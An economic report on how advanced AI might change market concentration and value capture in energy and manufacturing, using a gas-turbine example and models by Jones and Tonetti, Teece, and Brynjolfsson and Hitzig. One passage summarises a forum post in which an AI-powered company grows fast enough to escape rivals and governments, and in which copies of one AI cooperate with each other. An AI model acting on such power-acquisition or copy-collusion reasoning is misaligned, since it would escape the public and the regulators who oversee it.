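# Advanced AI and market concentration in energy and manufacturing

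## The question and the terms it needs

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of the sales in a market. It varies widely across energy and manufacturing. Three companies build most of the world's largest gas turbines, while thousands of machine shops cut metal parts to order. Engineering is part of the reason. A new turbine takes years of specialised design work, which a firm has to pay for before it sells any turbines, so only firms that expect large sales can afford to develop one. AI systems that did much of the engineering would change how large those expected sales need to be.

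People disagree about how advanced AI will affect market concentration in energy and manufacturing. Cheap engineering might make the owners of factories and power plants more valuable without reducing their number. Or a handful of AI providers, the companies that build AI models and sell their use to other firms, might take over the engineering. Physical firms, whose main business is making, building or running physical things, would then work from the providers' designs. The disagreement involves two questions, who earns the money and how many firms there are, and people often use evidence about one to answer the other. Participants in a public quarrel in August 2026 confused the two questions in this way.

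### The dispute of August 2026

On 14 August, the investor Gavin Baker, of the hedge fund Atreides Management, said on the business podcast *All-In* that several people he trusted had told him of a remark by Dario Amodei. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the AI provider that makes the Claude models. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the remark as "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point." In a longer Chinese account, *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), Baker adds that he would probably not bet on it, because Anthropic is a long way from recovering rockets. One of the hosts joked that somebody would still have to deliver lunch. Both were objecting that much of the economy involves moving physical things, which Anthropic does not do.

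Anthropic denied the story. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, called it "completely false", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World*, and Sasha de Marigny, the company's communications chief, called it "complete and utter nonsense". Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight, then said the larger problem was that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it. Amodei published two long posts on 15 August, and David Sacks, a host of the podcast, pointed out that neither mentions the alleged remark. The remark is still hearsay, because Baker reported it second-hand from people he did not name.

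In a passage that 瓦砾村夫 translates in full, Douglas also wrote that economic concentration is among Anthropic's greatest worries, and that the AI market is currently the most competitive in the world, with the largest companies all trying to sell smarter and cheaper models. If all goes well, Douglas argued, the cost of everything will fall to the cost of energy, which threatens the advantages that protect many established firms. This is a striking claim for turbine makers because it implies that engineering and manufacturing would add almost nothing to a product's cost, and that energy would be the only scarce input left.

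Amodei's posts concern power more than prices. He wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", and attributed this mainly to scaling laws rather than regulation. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) explains that under these measured regularities, a model's performance improves as the resources used to build it increase. Whoever can spend the most on computing can have the best model. Amodei had already expressed unease in February, when he said the concentration came about "almost overnight, almost by accident", as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reported. Kahn also attributes to Amodei the statement that this tendency is very different from a future with only one or a few companies, but neither post contains it.

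Everyone in the exchange had money at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Baker was an early investor in SpaceX, whose subsidiary xAI competes with Anthropic. More important for this report, the argument from scaling laws gives a reason to expect few AI providers at the frontier, but it doesn't establish how many companies will build turbines.

Large organisations have historically stopped growing when the cost of coordinating their people exceeded the benefit, which left room for smaller, nimbler rivals. A forum post, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, argues that the first company with vastly superhuman AI could grow past that limit because AI agents interact much faster than people do, and that a start-up could then no longer win by being cleverer or leaner. Threatened rivals and governments need time to combine against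 the company, and it escapes them only if it grows faster than they can act. A commenter adds that copies of one AI may cooperate better with each other than with another company's AI, which would further favour a single giant.

The post's main evidence is Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. Growth then slowed. Kahn, citing a Bloomberg story, reports a figure of $65 billion by August, which is about 38 percent above the May level. For energy and manufacturing, the post's weaker point is its assumption that agents can carry out a start-up's whole project. This is easy to picture for software, but for a turbine it depends on what the project consists of.

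### From requirements to service: a gas turbine

A gas turbine in a power station compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a shaft that drives a generator. The work starts with the buyer setting requirements for the turbine's output, fuel, efficiency, start-up time and nitrogen oxide limit. AI could draft these requirements and test them against forecasts of weather and power prices, but someone with money and a site still has to commit to them.

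Next, engineers design the turbine, choosing how hard to compress the air, how many rows of blades to use and what shape each blade should have. The first row behind the flame is the hardest to design, because the gas there is hotter than the melting point of the blades' nickel alloy. Cooler air flowing through internal channels and a ceramic coating on the surface keep the blades from melting. More cooling air makes the blades last longer but the turbine less efficient, and the design involves many such tradeoffs. The result is a set of files, so in principle AI could do nearly all of this step.

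The same goes for simulation, in which engineers calculate airflow, heat, stress and vibration before they build anything. AI could set up the calculations and learn fast approximations of them, so that a team could try thousands of variants instead of dozens. But a simulation's accuracy depends on the measurements behind it. Engineers learn from machines in service how a coating wears after three years of daily starts, and the companies that built those machines hold most of the records.

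After designing the machine on a computer, the maker has to build a prototype. A foundry casts the blades, which in many designs are each grown as a single crystal of metal, and a forge presses the rotor discs. The maker then fits the prototype with sensors and runs it at full load. AI could plan the tests and interpret the results, but 8,000 hours of running take eleven months however good the design is.

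The certification a turbine needs depends on where it will be used. An aircraft engine needs a type certificate from an aviation regulator, which involves tests such as releasing a fan blade at full speed to see whether the casing holds. A power-station turbine needs approval from several bodies, including the agency that grants the site's air permit, the grid operator and the insurer. AI could write most of the paperwork, but these agencies and firms would still decide whether to approve the turbine.

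Series production needs vacuum furnaces, forges, very large machine tools and crews who know how to use them. A maker takes years to add such capacity. Service then lasts for decades. AI could monitor the sensors and predict failures, but a crew has to open the casing and fit new blades, which often come from the original maker under a long contract signed at the time of sale.

AI could do most of the design and simulation, and much of the planning, paperwork and monitoring at the other steps. But casting, testing, approval, assembly and repair also need materials, machines or permits. If these steps limit total output no matter how well the others go, economists call them weak links.

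### Concentration, market power and value capture

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, also called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Take each firm's share of sales in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. It would be 1,000 for ten equal firms and 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms more weight than their share. If the two smallest of the four firms merged, the index would rise to 3,400. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same figure, so the four unequal firms are about as concentrated as 3.3 equal ones. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index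 above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

The concentration index depends on how the market is defined. If ten turbine makers of equal size all buy their designs from one AI provider, the index is 1,000 for making turbines and 10,000 for designing them. Someone who measured only manufacturing would conclude that the industry is competitive.

Concentration also differs from market power, which is a firm's ability to hold its price above cost without losing most of its customers. Economists measure market power by the markup, the price divided by the cost of making one more unit. Two firms with identical products and spare capacity may undercut each other until the markup is close to 1, even though a market with only two firms is highly concentrated. Conversely, a turbine maker with a small share of sales may charge several times the production cost for a spare blade that fits only its own machines.

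A high markup does not guarantee a profit. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, notes that AI systems cost a great deal to develop and little to copy. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and $1 per unit of use to run, and the provider charges $3 per unit. The markup is 3, but the provider must sell five billion units to recover the cost of training.

Value capture is the share of the gain from a technology that a given firm or group keeps as income. To see how it differs from the other two, suppose AI cuts the cost of a $100 million turbine by $20 million. If only one AI provider can do the work, it can charge the turbine maker nearly $20 million. If three providers offer equally good models, competition may push the fee down to $1 million. The remaining $19 million can then go to the turbine makers or to their customers, the power companies, without any change in the number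 of AI providers or the little they earn. Makers with idle factories will cut prices to win orders, so the power companies gain, but makers with full order books have no reason to cut prices and will keep the money.

### Supply chains, entry and open models

An upstream firm supplies an input, and a downstream firm buys it and sells nearer to the final user. An AI provider is upstream of a turbine maker, which is upstream of a power company. AI providers also have suppliers. *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands*, a Signal/Noise newsletter, cites a SpaceX filing that describes a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for a data centre with 220,000 Nvidia chips. Either side can end the contract on ninety days' notice. The data centre draws 300 megawatts, so a power company is also upstream of the AI provider, which makes the chain a loop. The newsletter infers that owners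 of computing may collect the gain that investors expect AI providers to keep. The contract shows that Anthropic depends on SpaceX and how much it pays, but not who would win a harder round of bargaining, since SpaceX would lose a very large customer if the contract ended.

Free entry is the assumption that new firms join a market until one more would make a loss. Suppose turbine makers together earn $1 billion above their running costs, and each must spend $200 million on design, testing and approval before it can sell anything. The market then has room for five firms. If AI halved that initial cost, the market would have room for somewhat fewer than ten, because each new firm pushes prices down. How far AI lowers the cost depends on how much of it is design.

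Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. A turbine maker could use such a model without sending confidential drawings to an AI provider or paying it for each use. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei, who opposes a ban on these models, agrees that they can expand access, competition and customer control. But he argues that they help only in part, because "they simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute". That objection is strong for anyone who wants to train a frontier model or serve millions of users, but weaker for a manufacturer that runs a finished model on its own designs, which takes far fewer chips.

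### Four possible outcomes

Counting designers and makers separately gives four combinations.

| | Many firms make | Few firms make |
|---|---|---|
| **Many firms design** | Engineering is cheap and widely available, and many physical firms use it to build their own products | Almost anyone can produce a good design, but few have the factories, permits and service crews to build it |
| **Few firms design** | A few AI providers do the engineering, and many manufacturers build to their designs | A few companies control both the engineering and the factories |

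Among those who think cheap design makes physical firms more valuable, the optimists expect many designers and many makers. Those who think AI providers will take over engineering expect few designers and many makers, and the example they most often have in mind is Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's company for AI in engineering. A third group expects designs to become plentiful while a few established equipment makers gain the most, because only they can build at scale. The remark Baker passed on describes the extreme case of few designers and few makers, in which one company does both. For that to happen, an AI provider would have to acquire factories as well as engineering skill, or robots would have to make factory work as easy to copy as software.

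GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries already dominate the market for large gas turbines, and each designs what it builds. The first two views predict that the number of firms in this market will change. The third predicts that the same firms will continue to dominate manufacturing even after they no longer dominate design.

It is harder to say who "designs" a product once every engineer works with AI. A manufacturer that sets its own requirements, chooses among designs and could switch to another AI provider's model is still a designer, much as a firm that rents its software is. If only one provider's model can do the work, the engineering has passed to that provider. Signal/Noise suggests that, as a practical test, any firm that relies on AI switch its main workflow to a different model and time how long that takes.

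## The view that cheap design makes physical firms more valuable

People who expect physical firms to gain from AI argue that production capacity will still be scarce once engineering is cheap. Suppose two companies have a turbine design worth building, and only one foundry can cast the blades. If AI gives eighteen more companies a good design, all twenty will bid for the same casting slots, and the foundry can charge more without casting more blades. Companies that sell designs will have more competitors and have to cut prices, so income will move from design to casting.

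In energy and heavy industry, the inputs most likely to stay scarce are plants, materials, permits and skilled work. A better steel mill design doesn't shorten the wait for a grid connection or the time it takes to train an electrician. Christian Catalini, who studies the economics of innovation at MIT, wrote in an August 2026 essay that value will flow "to whoever controls what stays scarce". He was partly responding to the remark Baker attributed to Amodei, and concluded that Anthropic may become one of the world's most valuable companies but will never be the only one.

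In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones describes the same pattern in computing. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. In slides for a talk in May, Jones concluded that weak links earn high returns because they are the source of scarcity.

### Weak links and the income of computers

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this idea into a model. It is a preliminary version, and they warn that the numbers may change. They treat production as a set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do, and combine the tasks like this:

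Y = (a₁X₁^r + a₂X₂^r + … + aₙXₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, each X is the amount of one task, and each a is that task's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0.5 and design becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to building, firms use only about 5 percent more design for each unit of building. They spend a smaller share of their money on design, because its relative price fell by more than its relative use rose.

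When the elasticity is below 1, the exponent r is negative, so the term for a very plentiful task shrinks towards zero and only the scarce tasks limit output. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 as their baseline.

Their most striking evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, and the price of computing has collapsed. Value added is a firm's sales minus the materials and services it buys. The share of US private-sector value added that went to information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but has fallen to 3.0 percent since 2000. Businesses use far more computing than they did in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as expected if the elasticity is below 1.

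In the model, machines' share of income rises when they take over a task from people and falls when they get better at tasks they already do. AI providers could therefore earn a growing share of engineering income for years as their systems take over more tasks, even if each task keeps getting cheaper.

The IT share also measures payments for IT across the whole economy, not the profits of the companies that sell it. While the share was falling, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia became some of the most valuable companies in the world. The evidence supports the claim that a plentiful input earns a smaller share, but it doesn't rule out a very profitable AI provider.

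Jones and Tonetti also calculate what unlimited software would add to GDP. With competitive prices, software's share of income, s, equals its share of the sum in the brackets above. If software becomes unlimited, its term disappears and the rest of the sum, 1 − s, remains. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is estimated at about 2 percent of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives 1/0.98, so unlimited software would make the economy only about 2 percent larger. The gain would be 0.7 percent with an elasticity of 0.25 and 6 percent with 0.75.

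The same formula can be applied to one product. If engineering makes up a tenth of a turbine's cost and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited engineering would raise output by 11 percent with the same foundries, metal and crews.

The gains in output grow quickly with the automated share. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work that AI could do accounts for a third of GDP. Unlimited amounts of this work would raise output by 50 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and more than triple it with an elasticity of 0.75. These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. In their simulations of the future, automation keeps spreading and growth slowly speeds up.

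### Design and building: a worked example

Suppose output depends only on design (D) and building (B), which have equal weight. Both start at 1, so output is 1 and each input earns half the income. AI then raises D to 100, while B stays at 1.

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output is

Y = 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1/0.505 = 1.98

A hundred times as much design raises output from 1 to only 1.98. Design's share of income is its part of the sum, 0.005/0.505, or about 1 percent. From there, even an infinite amount of design would raise output only to 2, while doubling the amount of building would raise it to 3.92.

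With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and the result is very different:

Y = (0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √1)² = 5.5² = 30.25

Design now accounts for 5 of the 5.5 in the brackets, so its share of income rises to 91 percent. The table adds two more elasticities and shows how much each input earns, in units of output.

| Case | Output | Design's share | Design earns | Building earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
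| Elasticity 0.3 | 1.35 | under 0.01% | almost 0 | 1.35 |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 1.98 | 1% | 0.02 | 1.96 |
| Elasticity 1 | 10 | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Elasticity 2 | 30.25 | 91% | 27.50 | 2.75 |

The last column, which people on both sides tend to overlook, shows that building earns more than before in every case. It earns more with an elasticity of 2, when its share drops to 9 percent, than with 0.5, when its share is 99 percent. Factory owners can therefore gain from cheap design even if AI providers gain far more. The elasticity determines the split of income between design and building, but building gains either way as long as design is sold competitively and building stays scarce.

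These incomes are measured in units of output, so they don't allow for a fall in the product's price. If turbine makers sell nearly twice as many turbines, the price of each may fall. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price would have to fall by about three quarters before the builders were worse off than at the start.

### Which elasticity fits engineering?

Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity of substitution between engineering and building. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with a mean estimate of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7, but these are all for capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower still, because the estimates also reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines. This is reasonable for the economy as a whole, but a turbine maker faces a different choice, between more design work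 and more castings.

For a mature product, the elasticity is probably well below 1. Once a maker has a good turbine design, it can build hundreds of copies, and a second, equally good design adds almost nothing. Better designs can get more from the same materials, but only up to a point. The best gas-fired plants that also use the turbine's waste heat already convert more than 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so no design could double the electricity they get from each unit of fuel.

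However, engineers can sometimes design around a scarce input. If a new blade shape let ordinary foundries do the casting, or a new design let makers weld reactor vessels from plates instead of ordering very large forgings, better design would replace scarce equipment and the elasticity would be higher. Such changes take time because makers have to test the new part, get it approved and persuade customers to buy it, so the elasticity is likely to be higher over ten years than over one.

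Design may also be worth much more for technologies that don't work yet. A company with a factory but no workable product has nothing to sell, and a good enough design could create a market. The weak-link argument is strongest for established products such as large gas turbines, transformers and steel, where buyers mostly want more of what engineers already know how to design.

### Teece's theory of complementary assets

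The weak-link model explains which inputs earn more, but it leaves out inventors, imitators and contracts. The economist David Teece dealt with these in a 1986 article about why pioneers so often fail to profit from their inventions. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a later version of the article, explains who profits mainly by how hard the invention is to copy and who owns the other things needed to sell it.

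Teece calls the conditions that determine how well an invention can be protected the "appropriability regime". It is tight if patents, secrecy or the nature of the technology keep imitators out, and loose if they can copy the invention easily. The other things needed to sell the invention, such as manufacturing, distribution and repair, are complementary assets. Some of these are generic, like the equipment in a running-shoe factory, which can make almost any company's shoes once the moulds for the soles are changed. Specialised assets are tied to a particular innovation, like the separate repair facilities that Mazda's rotary engine needed.

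If an invention is easy to copy and needs specialised assets, the owners of those assets can take most of the profit. Teece writes that established firms with a complete monopoly over the assets could conceivably take all of it. An inventor with a tight patent is much safer, and can simply license the technology if the assets it needs are generic.

Teece's main example is the CT scanner, which combines X-ray images into a cross-section of the body. The British company EMI developed it and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use the machine, and EMI was poorly equipped to provide them. Competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features. Two of them, General Electric and Technicare, already sold and serviced medical equipment. Technicare had taken the lead by 1978, and General Electric soon overtook it. EMI's engineer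 Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the same year that the failing scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

In *Three theses on AI value capture* (May 2026), Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue instead that EMI failed because it spent all its scanner revenue on staying ahead. They use the case to warn AI providers, which must keep paying for ever more expensive training. But General Electric also spent heavily on improving its scanner, and it prospered. Teece's explanation accounts for this difference, although he notes that new US rules on hospital spending also shrank the market in 1977.

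Under this theory, cheap turbine design by AI would benefit some physical firms much more than others. A foundry that can grow single-crystal blades owns a specialised asset, and so does a company with trained service crews and decades of operating records. A machine shop that cuts ordinary parts has thousands of competitors, so cheap design may bring it more orders without letting it raise its prices.

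Teece went further and warned that the United States couldn't thrive as a designer while other countries did the manufacturing, because profits would go mainly to low-cost manufacturers. Nvidia is a counterexample, since it designs chips that other companies make and is extremely profitable. His theory can explain this because Nvidia's products are hard to copy, but that explanation implies that physical firms will benefit only if AI engineering turns out to be easy to imitate.

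### Catalini, Garicano and Saa-Requejo on AI

Catalini argues that cheap design will make physical firms more valuable. AI models are hard to protect and easy to learn from, so value should go to whatever limits large-scale use. This fits Teece's view in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* (2018). Teece listed AI among technologies that many industries can build on, and wrote that the pioneers of such technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value. Catalini supports the claim with cases from the history of steam, electricity and railways.

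Catalini considers what he calls a learning loop the most defensible asset. A company uses AI in its operations, measures the results and uses them to improve the system. A turbine maker could let a model adjust its casting process, inspect the blades and retrain the model on the defects. An AI provider can't see those defects unless the maker shares the data. Catalini expects companies with such data to combine it with open-weight models, and to match or beat the best general models at lower cost on the tasks that matter to them. In a September column, *AI시장, 세 갈래로 쪼개지고 있다*, Catalini (2026) adds that companies first tried open-weight models because they were cheap but keep using them because they offer more control.

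Catalini also argues that shortages of computing hardware won't last, because they are physical and visible, and high prices attract investment in new capacity. The same is true of foundries and turbine factories, which weakens the case for physical firms. If investors can build more of them, the high returns will shrink over time and customers will get the gain. Only assets that investors can't easily reproduce, such as a good site, a rare permit or a service network built up over decades, would keep earning high returns.

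Garicano and Saa-Requejo reach a similar conclusion from the AI providers' position in the supply chain. Providers buy from suppliers that face little competition, especially the makers of advanced chips, and sell to customers who can switch providers by changing a setting. Open-weight models limit what the providers can charge. In May, a million output tokens (short pieces of text) cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5, the most widely used Chinese model.

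The authors use "physical providers" mostly to mean chip makers, so their argument doesn't carry over directly to steel or turbines. Manufacturers belong mainly to what the authors call the implementation layer, the organisations that put models to use. The authors argue that these organisations are held back by the need to redesign how people work, settle who may make decisions and overcome resistance, and rarely by a lack of intelligence. For example, the United States spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors still spend about half their day completing them.

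Garicano and Saa-Requejo mention one manufacturing case, machine tools. They think AI providers might pull ahead by learning from use, as Google did in search, but that this will be difficult where users keep full control of their data, as in machine tool manufacturing. They are less confident about software, and accept that providers might gain such an advantage from coding. Their argument therefore depends on manufacturers keeping their data, which some may be willing to trade for a better model.

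Teece's theory can also lead to pessimism about competition. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) apply it to the AI industry in *Old Moats for New Models* and also conclude that the models are hard to protect, but they expect tight control over complementary assets to produce a concentrated AI market. In a discussion of the paper, the economist Joshua Gans identifies those assets as computing power and data, and doubts that they will prove decisive. He recalls that in the 1990s many people, including him, thought the owners of the cables into people's homes would win the internet economy. Google, which didn't exist when people began to worry about this, won it by solving the problem of finding information. A forecast that foundries or permits will be the scarce asset in twenty years could be wrong in the same way.

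### Could small teams build what only large firms could?

The most optimistic version of the view is that cheap design will also let new manufacturers enter the market. If AI did most of the engineering that a firm has to pay for before its first sale, a small team with a good idea could compete. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz promotes start-ups of this kind. In its *Designing the Physical World with AI* (2026), the heads of Unlimited Industries and Diode Computers discuss automating the design of construction projects and electronics, and how manufacturing constraints affect the use of AI.

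Whether cheap design makes physical firms more valuable depends on whether the assets needed to make the product are, in Teece's terms, generic or specialised. Suppose a newcomer needs 300 engineers for four years at $250,000 a year each, or $300 million, and AI cuts this to 20 engineers and $20 million. If the product is a circuit board, contract manufacturers will build it for anyone who pays, so AI has removed most of the cost of entry. If the product is a large turbine and the newcomer also needs $2 billion for a foundry, a test stand and approval, the total falls by only 12 percent, from $2.3 billion to $2.02 billion. The newcomer would still need a very rich investor or a partnership with an established maker.

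Learning loops also favour firms that already have many machines in service. A company with a thousand turbines learns about a new kind of crack sooner than a company with three. AI may let the small company analyse its data just as well, but it will have less data.

### Income shares and the number of firms

A larger income share for building doesn't mean there will be many builders. Jones and Tonetti use a single representative firm that takes prices as given, so their model doesn't include the number of firms. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, building earns 99 percent of the income whether one company owns all of it or a hundred do. If four of five equal builders merged, the Herfindahl index would rise from 2,000 to 6,800, but building's calculated share would still be 99 percent.

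Scarcity may even limit the number of firms. The foundry in the opening example earns more because its customers have no other supplier. Teece observes that large firms are more likely to own the specialised assets when a new product appears. As an industry matures and established companies gain control of these assets, newcomers find it harder to enter and often have to form alliances with those companies. The assets that protect physical firms from AI providers can therefore also protect them from new competitors.

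In the example, "building" covers everything except design, and physical firms don't own all of it. If skilled welders are the scarce input, a turbine maker may have to pay them much of its gain in wages. In slides from February, Jones names talented people as the scarce input in automation. Owners of land, metal ores and grid connections could also collect part of the gain.

The income shares also assume that design sells at a competitive price. Suppose instead that one AI provider owns the only model that can supply 100 units of design. A builder that rejects its terms can hire human designers, produce 1 unit of output, pay them 0.5 and keep 0.5. With AI, the builder produces 1.98 units, so the provider can charge a fixed fee of up to 1.48. At that fee, design's share of income is 75 percent instead of 1 percent, even though the elasticity is still 0.5.

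A competing model changes this result even if it is much worse. Suppose anyone can download a model that supplies 50 units of design and costs almost nothing to run. The builder can produce 1.96 with it, so the leading provider can charge no more than 0.02 for its better model. If the elasticity were 2, the builder could produce only 16.3 with the weaker model instead of 30.25, so the leader could still charge almost 14. A low elasticity therefore also helps physical firms by making a lead in design worth very little once an adequate alternative exists.

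For general AI models, such alternatives exist. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model in September trailed the closed leader by three points on a widely used index, at 60 percent of the price, and was about four months behind. But customers don't always use the alternatives. Nagle and Yue, in research reported by MIT Sloan, found that open models reach about 90 percent of closed models' performance at release and cost 87 percent less to run. They estimate that switching to open models where they suit the job could cut average spending by more than 70 percent. The newsletter Interconnects identifies coding as the first large market where customers will keep paying a substantial premium for better intelligence.

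Three providers account for about 88 percent of US companies' use of AI through direct software connections, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works for the AI company Reflection. Three firms can still compete hard on price, so their combined share doesn't show how much they can charge. Gahntz's *Who Wins AI?* (2026) describes four possible AI markets and considers it an open question whether models will become interchangeable.

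These figures describe general-purpose models. An open-weight model that nearly matches the leader at writing software may be much further behind at predicting how a turbine blade will crack, particularly if the leader was trained on data nobody else has. The venture investor Alexa von Tobel told The Information that AI models for the physical world are harder to replicate than software ones. If so, companies that sell engineering models to manufacturers could be the best protected from competition.

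## The view that a few AI providers take over engineering

People who expect AI providers to take over engineering argue that a model that can do engineering is expensive to build but costs little to use for one more project. Suppose it costs $10 billion to build and $1 million per project to run. A provider with 10,000 projects has an average cost of $2 million per project, while a rival with 1,000 projects has an average cost of $11 million. The larger provider can charge $5 million per project and make a good profit, but its rival would lose money at that price. A manufacturer whose own engineers cost $50 million per project would also save money by buying from the larger provider.

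If another company spent $10 billion on an equally good model, the two providers would undercut each other until the price was close to $1 million, and neither would get its money back. An investor who foresees this won't pay for the second model. General AI models haven't followed this pattern. Several companies have paid for frontier models and compete on price. The pattern is more likely in engineering, where a second company may be unable to get the data it needs.

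One engineering model might also serve many industries. Jeff Bezos, who runs Prometheus with the physicist Vik Bajaj, told CNBC (2026) that there are "literally thousands of kinds of manufacturing processes" and that any complex product uses many of them. Bajaj gave the example of the iPhone, which depends on methods ranging from casting, known since the Bronze Age, to inventions of the last few years. A model that has learned how nickel alloys crack in jet engines could apply that knowledge to power-station turbines, while separate specialists would each have to pay to learn it.

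The variety of processes could also leave room for specialists. *貝佐斯旗下 Prometheus 募資 120 億美元 AI 瞄準工業工程效率革命* (葉, 2026) names the start-up PhysicsX and the software companies Autodesk, Synopsys and Cadence as competitors of Prometheus. Synopsys and Cadence specialise in chip design, and much of what they know is of little use for designing a turbine. Engineering could therefore have one or two strong providers in each field instead of one for all fields.

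Finally, each project can improve the next. A manufacturer learns only from its own products, but a provider that works for a hundred manufacturers could learn from all of them. This depends on manufacturers sharing their data, and they might do so even if it hurts them as a group. Suppose there are ten foundries, and each can get a better model and save $5 million a year by sharing its records. Each foundry's records also help newcomers, whose competition costs each of the ten $1 million a year. A foundry therefore gains $4 million a year by sharing its own records, whatever the others do. But if all ten share, each gains $5 million and loses $10 million. A large manufacturer could keep its records from helping newcomers by insisting on a private copy of the model that learns only from its own data.

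### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning could not work because no planner can gather all the knowledge it requires. Much of this knowledge is local, changes quickly or is hard to put into words, so the people on the spot have to make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask how much of this argument still holds if AI can collect and process that knowledge.

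The argument uses the property-rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed. No contract can cover every situation, so the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. Ownership gives people bargaining power, and they put more effort into a business when they can bargain for a share of the result.

The simplest version has a head office and two local managers, as in a café franchise. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the income according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which the three could have joined the business. The managers cannot team up without the head office.

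Two numbers affect the choice of owner. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when the head office directs both cafés than when it works with hers alone. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of her effort's value that she could still get if she owned her café and ran it without the head office.

If the head office owns both cafés, the manager's reward for a little more effort includes λ/6. If she owns her café, it includes 1/6 + α/2. The sixth is the chance that she joins right after the head office and before the other manager. The half is the chance that she joins before the head office and has to manage without it. The rest of her reward is the same either way. Her incentive is therefore stronger under the head office's ownership if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

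λ > 1 + 3α

The head office also has at least as much reason to invest when it is the owner, so under this condition central ownership is better overall. Central ownership can be better even when the condition fails, if the head office's effort matters enough. With α at 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6. If the manager could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's idea of local knowledge. They assume that a café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and that she cannot pass this knowledge on. The head office now gains no bargaining power from owning the ovens, because it can't use them without her. But if it owns them, she can't work alone and has less reason to learn, so the managers should own the cafés.

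AI changes this result by writing the knowledge down. It can make old records searchable, learn skills from recordings of experts at work and find patterns no one had noticed. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn this from its sales data. The head office can then own both the café and the knowledge, and the condition above applies again.

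AI also lets the centre process more information. Suppose there are N local units and the head office can keep track of only K of them. If the units are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 20 units, α at 0.2 and a head office that can follow five of them, λ has to exceed 4.9. If AI lets the head office follow all 20, λ only has to exceed 1.2.

The centre in this model is a firm's own head office, so applying the model to AI providers takes an extra step. A turbine maker that uses AI to absorb its foundries' knowledge becomes larger itself, and the AI provider may get only a fee. The model also concerns the ownership of physical assets. An AI provider that became the centre would have reason to own the factories too, so the model supports AI providers buying manufacturers more than it supports them selling manufacturers software.

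The gain from coordination also has to be large. A blade foundry and a turbine assembly plant depend on each other's schedules and tolerances, but a steel mill and a battery factory have little to coordinate. A provider that bought one company in each of twenty industries would gain little from directing them together, unless they all improved the same model.

In the model, managers have less reason to learn under central ownership because they can't work alone. A foundry will spend less on experiments if it expects an AI provider to absorb everything the foundry discovers. The provider would then have to pay for the experiments itself or run out of new knowledge to absorb.

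### Evidence from shops and software

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Much of their early evidence comes from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system built at its head office to tell each shop when to mix dough and bake, whether to call in more staff, and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 it had a system that generated each store's orders automatically. The four largest US retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent.

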